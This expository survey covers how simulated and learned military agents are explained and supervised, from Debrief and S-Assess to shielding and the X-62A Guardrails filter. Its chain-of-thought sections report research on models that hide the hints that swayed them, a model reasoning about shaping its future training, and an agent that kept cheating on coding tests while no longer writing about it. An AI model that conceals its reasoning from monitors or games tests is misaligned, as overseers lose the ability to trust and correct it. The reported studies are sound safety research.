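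The third way is risky for checking agents. Core and colleagues describe a simulated rifleman that fails to check its rules of engagement before firing. An observer who can only watch may need many runs before the rifleman fires at someone it should have spared. With an explanation system, the observer could ask about any single shot and find out whether the rules of engagement played a part. That would be much better than watching, but only if the explanation came from the code that fires the rifle. A separate description might include the check even though the code doesn't perform it, either because the description was wrong from the start or because a programmer later changed the code and forgot to update it. Core and colleagues acknowledge that hand-built descriptions are hard to maintain.

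Their second system did answer some "why" questions. It explained the behavior of a virtual doctor in a negotiation exercise, where the player is an Army captain who must persuade the doctor to move a clinic out of danger. In the sample session, the captain admits that an attack is coming, and the doctor breaks off the talks. The player can then ask why the negotiation failed, and learns that the doctor no longer trusted the captain. By asking a further question, the player learns that the doctor felt less solidarity with the captain, who was committed to an act the doctor did not want.

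The doctor's emotions and decisions depended on hundreds of Soar rules. The researchers concentrated on the rules that controlled trust and linked them to English paraphrases. The simulation already listed the conditions and effects of the doctor's physical actions, such as treating patients, and the researchers found some bugs in this model of the actions while importing it. They had planned an evaluation with users but not yet carried it out, so it is unknown whether the explanations taught anyone to negotiate better.

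### VISTA and a test with twelve users

SoarTech took a different approach from Debrief's with the same simulated pilot. It had already used VISTA, its toolkit for displaying what agents were doing, to build the Situational Awareness Panel, which showed an agent's goals and its picture of the situation. In *Explaining Agent Behavior*, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) added a second program, the explanation agent, which received a log of the pilot's behaviour but had no access to the pilot's rules.

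The explanation agent combined this log with facts about air combat, such as missile ranges, and with a description of how the developers had designed the pilot. If the user clicked on the goal "intercept", the panel could show the goal's purpose, the conditions that had led the pilot to adopt it, and the alternatives, with the reasons the pilot was not pursuing them. The design description could supply some of the rationale that Debrief lacked. Because the explanation agent was separate from the pilot, the explanations did not slow the pilot down, and other developers could use the toolkit with a different kind of agent.

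The drawback was that the explanation agent had to reconstruct the pilot's reasons instead of testing them. Suppose the pilot is designed to intercept only identified enemies, but a faulty rule makes it intercept any fast aircraft. If the target happens to be an identified enemy, the explanation will cite the identification, although the pilot would have attacked anyway. Debrief would have removed the identification, found that the pilot still attacked, and left the identification out of the explanation. The reconstruction would expose the fault only in a mission where the log showed an attack without an identification.

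SoarTech tested whether explanations helped people find errors. The twelve participants were six system testers, who had not developed intelligent agents, and six knowledge engineers, who had extensive experience programming them. All twelve studied a description of a correct interception and then examined three recorded missions. The pilot did everything right in one mission, chose the wrong missile in another, and began the interception earlier than its rules of engagement allowed in the third. Half of each group used the panel with explanations, and the other half used a reduced panel that showed roughly what a tester normally sees during an exercise.

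Both groups did well when a mistake was visible in the pilot's behaviour. The people with explanations were better at describing the pilot's hidden reasoning and more accurate about specific times and distances. Most of them also detected errors more consistently from one mission to the next. Taylor and colleagues note that a pilot sometimes took the right action, or nearly the right one, for the wrong reasons, and that such errors could be impossible to detect from the pilot's behaviour.

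This is the most direct evidence that explanations helped people check a simulated pilot, but it is limited. Each condition had only six people, and the published summary gives no scores. Besides the explanations, the full panel also showed the enemy's range and bearing and the pilot's current goals, which the reduced panel did not. Someone who can see the enemy's range may notice an early interception without asking for an explanation, so part of the benefit may have come from the better display.

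SoarTech had also wanted to test subject-matter experts, but none were available. The testers did almost as well as the knowledge engineers, probably because the task was simple and everyone had the same description of correct behaviour to check the missions against. Former fighter pilots would have had their own idea of a good interception, and might have used the explanations to find mistakes in that description as well as in the agent.

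## Do explanations of learned agents show why they acted?

SoarTech could describe the design of its simulated pilot because people had designed it. Nobody designs the tactics of a learned policy, so explanations of its actions have to come from experiments on the policy, measurements of its internals or, if the agent is a language model, what the model writes before it acts. All of these can produce a convincing account of an action, and researchers have found ways to test whether the account is true.

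### DARPA's programme and its users

The term "explainable AI" came from Full Spectrum Command, but DARPA did much to popularise it. The agency planned its explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The outline DARPA showed to prospective teams, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), has two areas for test problems, data analysis and autonomy. According to the text of the call in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, the autonomy problems would involve learned policies for systems carrying out simulated missions. In a later briefing, Gunning (2017) lists what a user wants to know, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?"

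The teams tested their explanations on people, and most found that users preferred a decision with an explanation to a decision alone. It was less clear whether the explanations helped. They improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could cancel the benefit. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong.

In 2019 Andrew Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University tested explanations of a learned agent on 124 people with no expertise in AI, who watched it play a simple strategy game. One group saw a map of the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice. A second saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent predicted from each action. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's decision-making significantly better than the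 group that saw neither.

Few published studies seem to have tested explanations of learned agents on military users, although the Pentagon paid for much of the research. *Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) describes a testbed for such a study. A program plays a junior analyst who examines past attacks on military networks and advises a human senior analyst. The program has to explain its advice because Army instructors told the researchers that the senior analyst would have to justify it to a commander. The researchers invented the incident reports because the real ones were too sensitive. Such secrecy probably helps explain why there are so few studies, as does the shortage of available experts that SoarTech had run into.

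### Changing an input and rerunning the policy

Debrief tested whether a fact mattered by deleting it and rerunning the decision. Researchers can test a neural network's inputs in a similar way. Suppose the small fighter network with twenty inputs gives a left turn a probability of 0.9. They change only the input for the opponent's heading and run the network again. If the probability falls to 0.4, the heading mattered at that moment, but if it stays at 0.9, the heading probably didn't matter. Twenty reruns are enough to rank all the inputs. These perturbation methods don't require anyone to understand the weights.

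Choosing the new value is the hard part. Debrief could delete the entry "hostile" because TacAir-Soar's rules could run without it, as they did whenever the pilot had not yet identified an aircraft. The network needs a number in every input, and zero cannot stand for "unknown" because a distance of zero means the opponent is at the fighter's own position and a heading of zero means north. An average value may not fit the other inputs. For example, an average airspeed makes little sense for an aircraft falling out of a stall. Training never covered such a combination, so the network's response to it may have little to do with its behaviour in real fights.

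When the input is a picture, a single pixel has no fixed meaning, since it may show sky in one frame and an enemy in the next. Researchers therefore blur or mask one small patch at a time, rerun the network and measure how much its scores for the possible actions change. Colouring each patch by the size of the change produces a saliency map. A bright patch over an enemy aircraft means that the scores are sensitive to those pixels. It doesn't show whether the agent is reacting to the enemy or only to the contrast between a dark shape and the sky.

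### A test of saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used such maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further evidence.

They then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of two Atari games whose contents they could edit. They could move a wall or an enemy and have the game draw a normal picture of the result, instead of blurring pixels.

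In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps light up around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. If it has, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the tunnel became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Also moving the ball and paddle to the left did not restore the pattern. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's location, so it was poor evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels in general.

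In Amidar, a maze game, the on-screen score was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player's figure. The researchers froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, some much more than others, usually because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. The agent evidently depended on the display in some way, but nobody could have worked out from the maps which changes would harm it.

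The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become brighter in the maps as they approached. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

Tests on two simple games with one training method show that a saliency map alone is not enough to establish a cause, though they don't rule out that maps sometimes reflect causes. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps only to find ideas worth testing.

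Their way of testing is more promising for simulated pilots than the maps are. A military simulator can easily move an aircraft, change its identity or remove its missiles, while keeping the network's inputs consistent with each other. This recovers much of what Debrief offered, because the tester can again change a named fact. Like Debrief, it has trouble with facts that duplicate each other, and the tester has to think of the right fact to change. By 2026, researchers were running thousands of these experiments on language models, which had seemed at first not to need them.

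### Reasons in words

Many language models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer who wants to know why a simulated commander attacked can read this explanation, but it can be convincing without being faithful, which means reflecting what produced the action.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly. Anything in the prompt that affects the answer should do so through the written reasoning, so someone who already has the reasoning would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. If a staff report in the prompt changes the commander's decision but the reasoning never mentions the report, the reasoning does not faithfully explain the decision.

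Researchers usually test for such shortcuts by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. They found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time.

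Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

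Young scored the reasoning in two ways. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three models judged only the cases where the program found none. The table gives the share of cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

| Hint | Single judge | Word search and panel |
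|---|---|---|
| the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| a label attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone got the answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The scoring method makes a large difference. Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the judge found that the answer rested on the professor's opinion in only about half of them. A reader who searches a commander's reasoning for the name of a report could likewise mistake a mention for reliance. The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here and 39 percent in the earlier experiment, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

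Another weakness of these experiments is that a model may give the hinted answer for a reason other than the hint (*Learning to Be Monitored*, 2026). Young reduced this problem by requiring the answer to have changed, but ran each question only once without a hint, so a few of the switches may have been chance.

People who see only the final answer learn less about what influenced it than people who also see the reasoning. In a related analysis of 10,506 cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 percent. A simulated commander's written orders and a short justification are therefore a poor substitute for the full log.

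*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used a test closer to the work of an agent that gathers its own information than multiple-choice questions are. The researchers gave 15 models open questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with signs of the user's own views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. The researchers counted how often an answer that followed the user's views came with reasoning that recorded a decision to do so.

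All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Some of the models with low rates rarely followed the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculated the share of all answers that followed it without recording the decision. That share was higher with tools for every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

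Instructions did not solve the problem. Asking the models to name the source of everything they used narrowed the gap for seven of them, but for four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent cases became more common when the information was in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably help either.

This result is awkward for military simulation because a language model that plays a commander may get most of its picture of the battle from reports that the surrounding program fetches for it. The experiment concerned users' preferences, not radar contacts, so the rates may differ, but we can't assume that the model's stated reasoning will mention every report that influenced it.

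Reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which models took an illogical step and carried on as if it were sound. To test whether the models could recognise such steps, the researchers had them grade their own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions with a confirmed fault of this kind, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. This is weak evidence that the strongest models are aware of their errors, although the researchers took the 13 correct flags as a sign that they are.

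### What people still learn from the reasoning

Incomplete reasoning can still be informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, but a commander that has to time the movements of six units probably needs to write out intermediate results. The paper also warns that some reasoning is "performative", because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

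Longer reasoning is not always more open. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a finding that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Gema and colleagues found that silent cases became rarer with longer reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, but not in DeepSeek V4 Pro. Young found no consistent relation between length and openness across models, and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which wrote the most, ranked tenth out of 12 for openness.

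Reading transcripts has also turned up things nobody was looking for. Højmark and Newman were reviewing routine tests of a language model for Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, when they noticed that the model sometimes reasoned about how its actions might affect its later training, although the test environments didn't mention training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do.

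This worried them because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep its goals. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, and they urge developers who find it to report it publicly.

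An expert who watched only the model's actions would have had little reason to object. The transcripts gave the researchers something specific to investigate, though they don't prove that the reasoning caused the actions. Worrying passages are worth following up even if the text is incomplete, but their absence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

Even frank reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that late in one kind of training, some of its models' reasoning about tests and graders became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

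Training can also make an agent's written reasoning a worse guide to why it acted. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. They then trained the agent to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating. With enough of this training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The developers of Full Spectrum Command knew which explanations they were removing, but developers who train an agent this way may not.

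### Debrief's method on a language model

Editing a prompt and rerunning the model can test why it acted without assuming that its stated reasoning is honest. This also works better than blurring pixels, because words have agreed meanings and an edited prompt can still be something a person might write. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. Its system collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. A second model then proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits.

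In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 responses. When the system changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the error occurred in one of 30 responses. The original names had evidently caused the error. In another case, a model invented a file name because its instructions required a reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

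An investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a developer could afford to examine any puzzling decision by a simulated commander, as long as the log contains the full prompt. The developer could find out, for instance, whether the commander would still have attacked without a particular report. But the explanations are summaries written by another model, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

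They used these measurements to test three tools that read a model's internal values. One answers questions about the values, another describes them in English, and the third lists the concepts that seem to be active. A second language model was given a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of the tools. None of them improved the predictions, and this was true for predictor models from three companies.

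A production rule links a condition to an action, such as "if the aircraft is hostile and in range, fire." The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, much as a list might contain "hostile aircraft" and "fire", but it hardly ever connected them. The English descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

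The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find secrets or odd habits deliberately trained into a model. Researchers can often spot these because a concept unrelated to the prompt stands out. The tools might therefore help expose a hidden habit in a simulated commander, but probably not an ordinary misjudgement of the situation. Karvonen and colleagues also used their tools only to read internal values, and methods that change those values may do better.

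Tracing a model's computation can sometimes supply the missing relation. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. Tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is far from replacing a search through a rule base.

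A model may have no better access to the causes of its behaviour than an outsider does. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their experiments, and the models became much better at predicting how an edit would change their own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same results predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. Other researchers have found some sign of privileged self-knowledge in experiments with planted hints. While the question remains open, a simulated commander's explanation of its own decision should be checked as carefully as an outsider's.

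## How are running agents supervised and kept within limits?

Most explanations of an agent's action come too late to change it. To stop a simulated pilot from attacking the wrong airfield, a person watching the exercise has to notice in time and give it a new order, or a program has to block the attack. Developers of rule-based agents tried both methods, and test teams now use versions of them on learned agents that fly real aircraft.

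### From four aircraft per person to fifty

Human controllers made the tactical decisions for semi-automated forces, so supervising these forces was the same job as controlling them. Jones and colleagues report that experienced users thought one person could realistically control up to four semi-automated aircraft. At that rate, a battle with 102 aircraft in the air would need 26 controllers.

TacAir-Soar needed far fewer human supervisors. In the Synthetic Theater of War 1997 exercise, its agents flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. They flew over 95 percent of the 722 scheduled sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Up to 102 agents ran at once, usually with only one or two people watching them. Two people for 102 aircraft is close to the ratio of fifty aircraft per person that American planners had hoped for in the mid-1990s.

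The comparison with four aircraft per controller slightly favors the agents. Watching is less work than controlling, and the one or two watchers do not include the people who entered the missions or the controllers who gave aircraft new orders during the battle. Some failures started with mistakes in entering mission data, or with controllers who sometimes redirected an aircraft and then forgot about it. An agent that a controller has ordered off its route may not return on its own. Other failures came from faulty simulated sensors, which gave the agents false information about the battle.

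Approving every one of TacAir-Soar's rules would not have prevented any of this, since correct rules could still act on wrong data. A human crew might have queried a strange target or a radar that made no sense. In *Self-Aware Synthetic Forces*, Beard, Nielsen and Kiessel describe such brittleness as a pervasive problem in very complex simulations. They attribute it to a lack of broader common sense, even in agents that encode a great deal of expert knowledge.

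Agents that needed little control could still do the wrong thing for the exercise. In the 1998 training week with F-16 pilots, TacAir-Soar's aircraft were supposed to strike enemy airfields and air defences while escorts kept enemy fighters away. According to Nielsen and colleagues, the agents shot down more aircraft than the trainees did in the first two days, but were too busy chasing enemies to carry out their own missions. The trainees then improved, and by the end of the week the agents almost always reached their targets.

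When trainees learn to exploit the habits of hand-written forces, instructors have to steer those forces manually. Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* that this limits how complex a scenario can be and takes time that the instructors should be spending on the trainees.

### Stepping in by radio

People redirected TacAir-Soar's aircraft by sending them messages, much as they would redirect a human pilot. Nielsen, Koss and colleagues describe more than 200 message templates in *Communication with Intelligent Agents*, such as an order to check in with a named controller on a given frequency at a given place. An agent compared each incoming message with the keywords in its templates. If a template matched, the agent extracted details such as the name, frequency and place from the message and acted on them. It could not process an incomplete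 message or a paraphrase that no template covered.

Users could send orders by voice or from an on-screen menu. Commercial speech-recognition software turned controllers' spoken orders into text, and new pilots could lead the agents into combat after about ten minutes' practice with the vocabulary. But an "um" or a long pause could make the software reject an order, especially a long one, and the speaker then had to start again. With the menu, the user picked a message such as "intercept bandit" or "hold at position" and filled in the call sign, position and height.

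When the Navy used TacAir-Soar to train air controllers aboard an assault ship, it preferred the menu to the speech system. An instructor listened to the trainee and selected the matching phrase from the menu, so the trainee could be less precise. But this put an extra person between the trainee and the aircraft, which the speech system had been meant to avoid.

Users could also change an agent's behaviour by editing its mission. TacAir-Soar's developers had built an editor with forms for the information a pilot would get in a briefing, such as the route and the target. People who couldn't write Soar rules could use it to give the agents new missions, but they could also make data-entry mistakes of the kind that caused trouble in 1997.

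A supervisor needed to know what each aircraft was doing to decide when to step in. The agents sent status reports whenever their mission entered a new phase and at regular intervals during a phase, for example every five minutes while on station. Each report gave the phase, the weapons left and, for an aircraft on station, the time remaining. A separate window could show every radio message an agent had sent or received. The reports could have reminded a controller of a forgotten aircraft if somebody read them, but 102 agents each reporting every five minutes would send about 20 reports a minute.

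The agents also had to decide whom to obey, since an enemy might transmit false orders. In 1998, a wingman agent asked its own leader for a code, then turned as soon as it received the right one and rejoined the formation. This check protects an aircraft from hijacking, but it also delays a legitimate supervisor, possibly when the agent is already doing something wrong.

In one demonstration, a program acted as the supervisor. This simulated weapons director, made by Lockheed Martin, sent radio orders to 40 TacAir-Soar aircraft and left the close fighting to them. Automating the supervisor removes the problem of limited human attention, but somebody then has to check the supervisor's rules as well as the agents'.

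### Limits inside the agent

Supervisors can't approve every shot in a battle with 102 aircraft, so most limits have to work without their approval. In a rule-based agent, the simplest limit is a condition in a rule. For instance, TacAir-Soar's rules took account of visibility over a target. In a 1998 demonstration with simulated clouds and a dust storm, the agents broke off both of their final attacks because visibility was too poor.

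Rules of engagement worked similarly in the fight that Debrief explained. But a condition in one rule does not restrict the others, so a developer who later adds another rule for firing must repeat the condition and may forget to.

Soar offers a safer method, because a rule can prohibit an operator no matter how many other rules propose it. A developer could write one rule that prohibits an agent from employing weapons when the rules of engagement are not satisfied. A reviewer could then read that rule instead of searching the whole rule base. The rule would still depend on the agent's own conclusions, so a shortcut like the one TacAir-Soar's pilots used to identify enemies would lift the prohibition too early.

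### Checking each operator against a separate model

A stronger safeguard would judge the agent's choices by a standard that does not come from its own rules. In *S-Assess*, Wallace (2005) built such a safeguard for Soar agents. Wallace assumed that the agent's knowledge is inadequate, because testers can try only some of the situations it will meet. Developers therefore write a separate, much simpler model of permitted behaviour, or derive one from recordings of an expert, and the agent carries this model while it runs.

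The monitor, S-Assess, runs inside the agent as 62 Soar rules that intervene after the agent has ranked its possible operators and before it selects one. Wallace considered putting the monitor outside, where it could watch several agents at once. He decided against this because an outside observer sees only actions, often after they have happened, and misses errors in the agent's choice of goals.

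The model of permitted behaviour, called the constraint model, is a tree like the ones in behaviour bounding, but with each step marked "always" or "sometimes". In Wallace's example, a pilot flying a mission can engage the enemy or fly to a waypoint. Engaging the enemy consists of destroying the lead aircraft and then its wingman. Suppose the pilot has just destroyed the lead aircraft. The scores below are invented, but the rest follows the example:

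1. The agent proposes two operators. It gives "return home" a score of 80 and "destroy wingman" a score of 60, so on its own it would return home.
2. S-Assess has kept a record of what the agent has done so far. Under "engage enemy", the record contains "destroy lead". S-Assess adds a temporary entry next to it.
3. It puts "return home" into the temporary entry and compares the record with the constraint model. The model has no such step under "engage enemy", so S-Assess rejects the operator.
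4. It tries "destroy wingman" in the same place. The model has this step, and the step that must come first is already in the record, so S-Assess accepts it.
5. Soar selects the best operator that is left, which is "destroy wingman".

If several operators pass, the agent uses its own scores to choose among them. If none passes, S-Assess reports an exception. Wallace does not specify the next step, but suggests that the agent could do nothing, fall back on more general knowledge or ask a human.

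The example also shows how a monitor can do harm. Suppose the pilot wanted to return home because it was almost out of fuel. The constraint model contains goals, actions and their order, but not fuel levels, so S-Assess would send the pilot back into the fight. The developers could add "return home" as something the pilot sometimes does, but the pilot could then go home at any point in the fight, even with full tanks. Wallace chose sequences of goals over limits on the agent's situation because sequences suit an agent that imitates people, but a limit on the situation would work better for fuel.

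Wallace tested S-Assess on a simulated household task in which a hungry agent had six actions for getting, preparing and eating food. Wallace deliberately gave the agent poor knowledge, so it suggested actions in any order, could preheat the oven repeatedly, and reached its goal only by luck. Wallace then wrote six constraint models and ran the agent 50 times with each. Some models specified a complete order of actions, while others specified a partial order or permitted fewer actions. In all 300 runs, the agent's behaviour was consistent with the constraint model in use.

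This shows that the 62 rules worked as intended, but not much more. S-Assess removes every operator that conflicts with the model, so a violation would have meant a bug in S-Assess. The planted errors were all wrong steps or steps in the wrong order, which are the kinds of error the model describes. A pilot agent that attacks at the right moment but picks the wrong aircraft would pass. An agent that suggests actions in any order will usually suggest a permitted one, so the test probably revealed little about what happens when every proposal is bad. Someone who knows how to cook can write a correct model for six actions, but writing one for TacAir-Soar's hundreds of operators would be much harder.

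S-Assess still had some practical advantages. If the rules of engagement changed, the developers could load a new constraint model without changing the agent. But the model and the record were stored in the agent's own working memory, so developers had to make sure that the agent's rules never overwrote them. Wallace planned to make the model and record read-only, which seems essential for a component meant to catch the agent's errors.

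### A trusted component that can overrule a learned one

Engineers use the same basic arrangement for learned controllers. The learned policy proposes an action, and a small conventional program checks it and can replace it. Aerospace engineers call this run-time assurance. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues helped to establish in 2018. Their method automatically generates the shield from a formal statement of the limits and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects the learner's choice if it would break the limits.

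This approach is attractive because only the monitor and the backup action have to be right, and people can write both as short, ordinary programs. They don't have to prove anything about the network's weights.

A good monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Suppose a fighter must stay above 1,000 metres. It is diving at 100 metres per second, and the backup manoeuvre, a hard pull-up, loses 250 metres of height. The network chooses an action every tenth of a second. At 1,300 metres, the monitor calculates that another tenth of a second in the dive would bring the fighter to 1,290 metres, and that a pull-up from there would bottom out at 1,040. It lets the dive continue. At 1,255 metres, the same calculation gives 995, so the monitor overrules the network and starts the pull-up, which bottoms out at 1,005. If the monitor waited until 1,000 metres to start the pull-up, the fighter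 would sink to 750.

The monitor can keep the aircraft within the limit only if the figure of 250 metres is right. If the fighter is heavier than assumed, or the pull-up starts late, the aircraft will break the limit even though the monitor has worked as designed.

Air forces already rely on a system like this to protect human pilots. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on fighters such as the F-16 and F-35 compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. This is particularly useful when the pilot has blacked out in a hard turn.

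### Guardrails on a modified F-16

A sudden switch to a backup manoeuvre can ruin whatever the pilot or policy was trying to do. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter called Guardrails that takes over gradually. Many times a second, it simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now, and finds the closest the aircraft would come to any limit. This distance is the margin, *h*. Guardrails then mixes the desired command with the backup command:

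command = (1 − *λ*) × desired + *λ* × backup, where *λ* = e<sup>−*βh*</sup>

With a large margin, *λ* is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. With no margin left, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant *β* determines how early the filter begins to interfere. The table shows the effect with *β* set to 0.01 per metre, for a pilot who asks for 0.5 g to steepen a dive while the backup asks for 3 g to pull out. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

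| Margin | Backup's share, *λ* | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 0.01 | 0.52 g |
| 100 metres | 0.37 | 1.42 g |
| 20 metres | 0.82 | 2.55 g |
| 0 metres | 1.00 | 3.00 g |

In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. A human pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The limits were a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross, and a load between 0.2 and 4 g. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. For the load, Guardrails cut off any command outside the range.

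The aircraft stayed within the height limits and never crossed the line, even when the pilot rolled hard towards it for about 25 seconds. It exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g. The filter's commands were within those limits, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the filter's model allowed for. A slightly stricter limit on the commands would probably fix this. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, as control passed back and forth.

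Singletary and colleagues set no limit on airspeed, and their model ignored both wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and they suggest adding further limits to prevent this. A filter can satisfy all its limits and still leave the aircraft in a bad position, just as S-Assess could keep a pilot to its tree of goals until the fuel ran out.

The mathematical guarantee holds whatever the pilot's skill or intentions, provided the desired commands change without sudden jumps as the aircraft's state changes. This is normally true of a network with continuous outputs but may not be of one that picks from a list of manoeuvres. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for supervising AI pilots too, but a person flew all 14 tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) comes closer to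 the case of a learned policy, though only in simulation. It describes a filter on an X-62A flown by a network that reinforcement learning had trained to hold a given height, heading and speed. When this course led towards another aircraft, the filter had to make the X-62A swerve.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

Learned agents had flown the real X-62A under human supervision before Guardrails did, in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials. Defense News (2024) reports that the agents that won in simulation had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that stop an aircraft from breaking up. For the real flights, they had to respect training rules, weapons engagement zones and, according to DefenseScoop (2024), clear avenues of fire.

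The first flights took place in December 2022. DARPA (2023) says that agents from four developers flew the aircraft, with a safety pilot aboard to take control if anything went wrong. By September 2023 the team had flown 21 test flights, the last of which were mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes how the team increased the risk in stages. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres before attacking nose to nose, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

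The safety pilots could disconnect the agent with a switch that worked independently of it. According to Kohler, the lack of such independent control was one reason machine learning had until then been prohibited in systems that fly an aircraft. Kohler says the pilots did not have to use the switch during the dogfights. Defense News reports more broadly that the two pilots aboard never had to take over.

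The switch was also useful because the agents kept changing. During the 21 flights, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, and sometimes loaded new agent software while the aircraft was in the air. No panel of experts could have judged each version as thoroughly as the Dutch instructors judged Toubman's opponents, but a safety pilot with an independent switch could use it without having approved the version that was flying.

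But a person is a poor safeguard against a last-second mistake. At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, and a pilot hardly has time to notice a wrong turn, reach for the switch and fly out of danger. The defensive manoeuvres and the minimum distance therefore mattered at least as much as the pilots. The minimum distance kept the aircraft far enough apart to survive a mistake, and the earlier flights gave the pilots some idea of what the agents would do.

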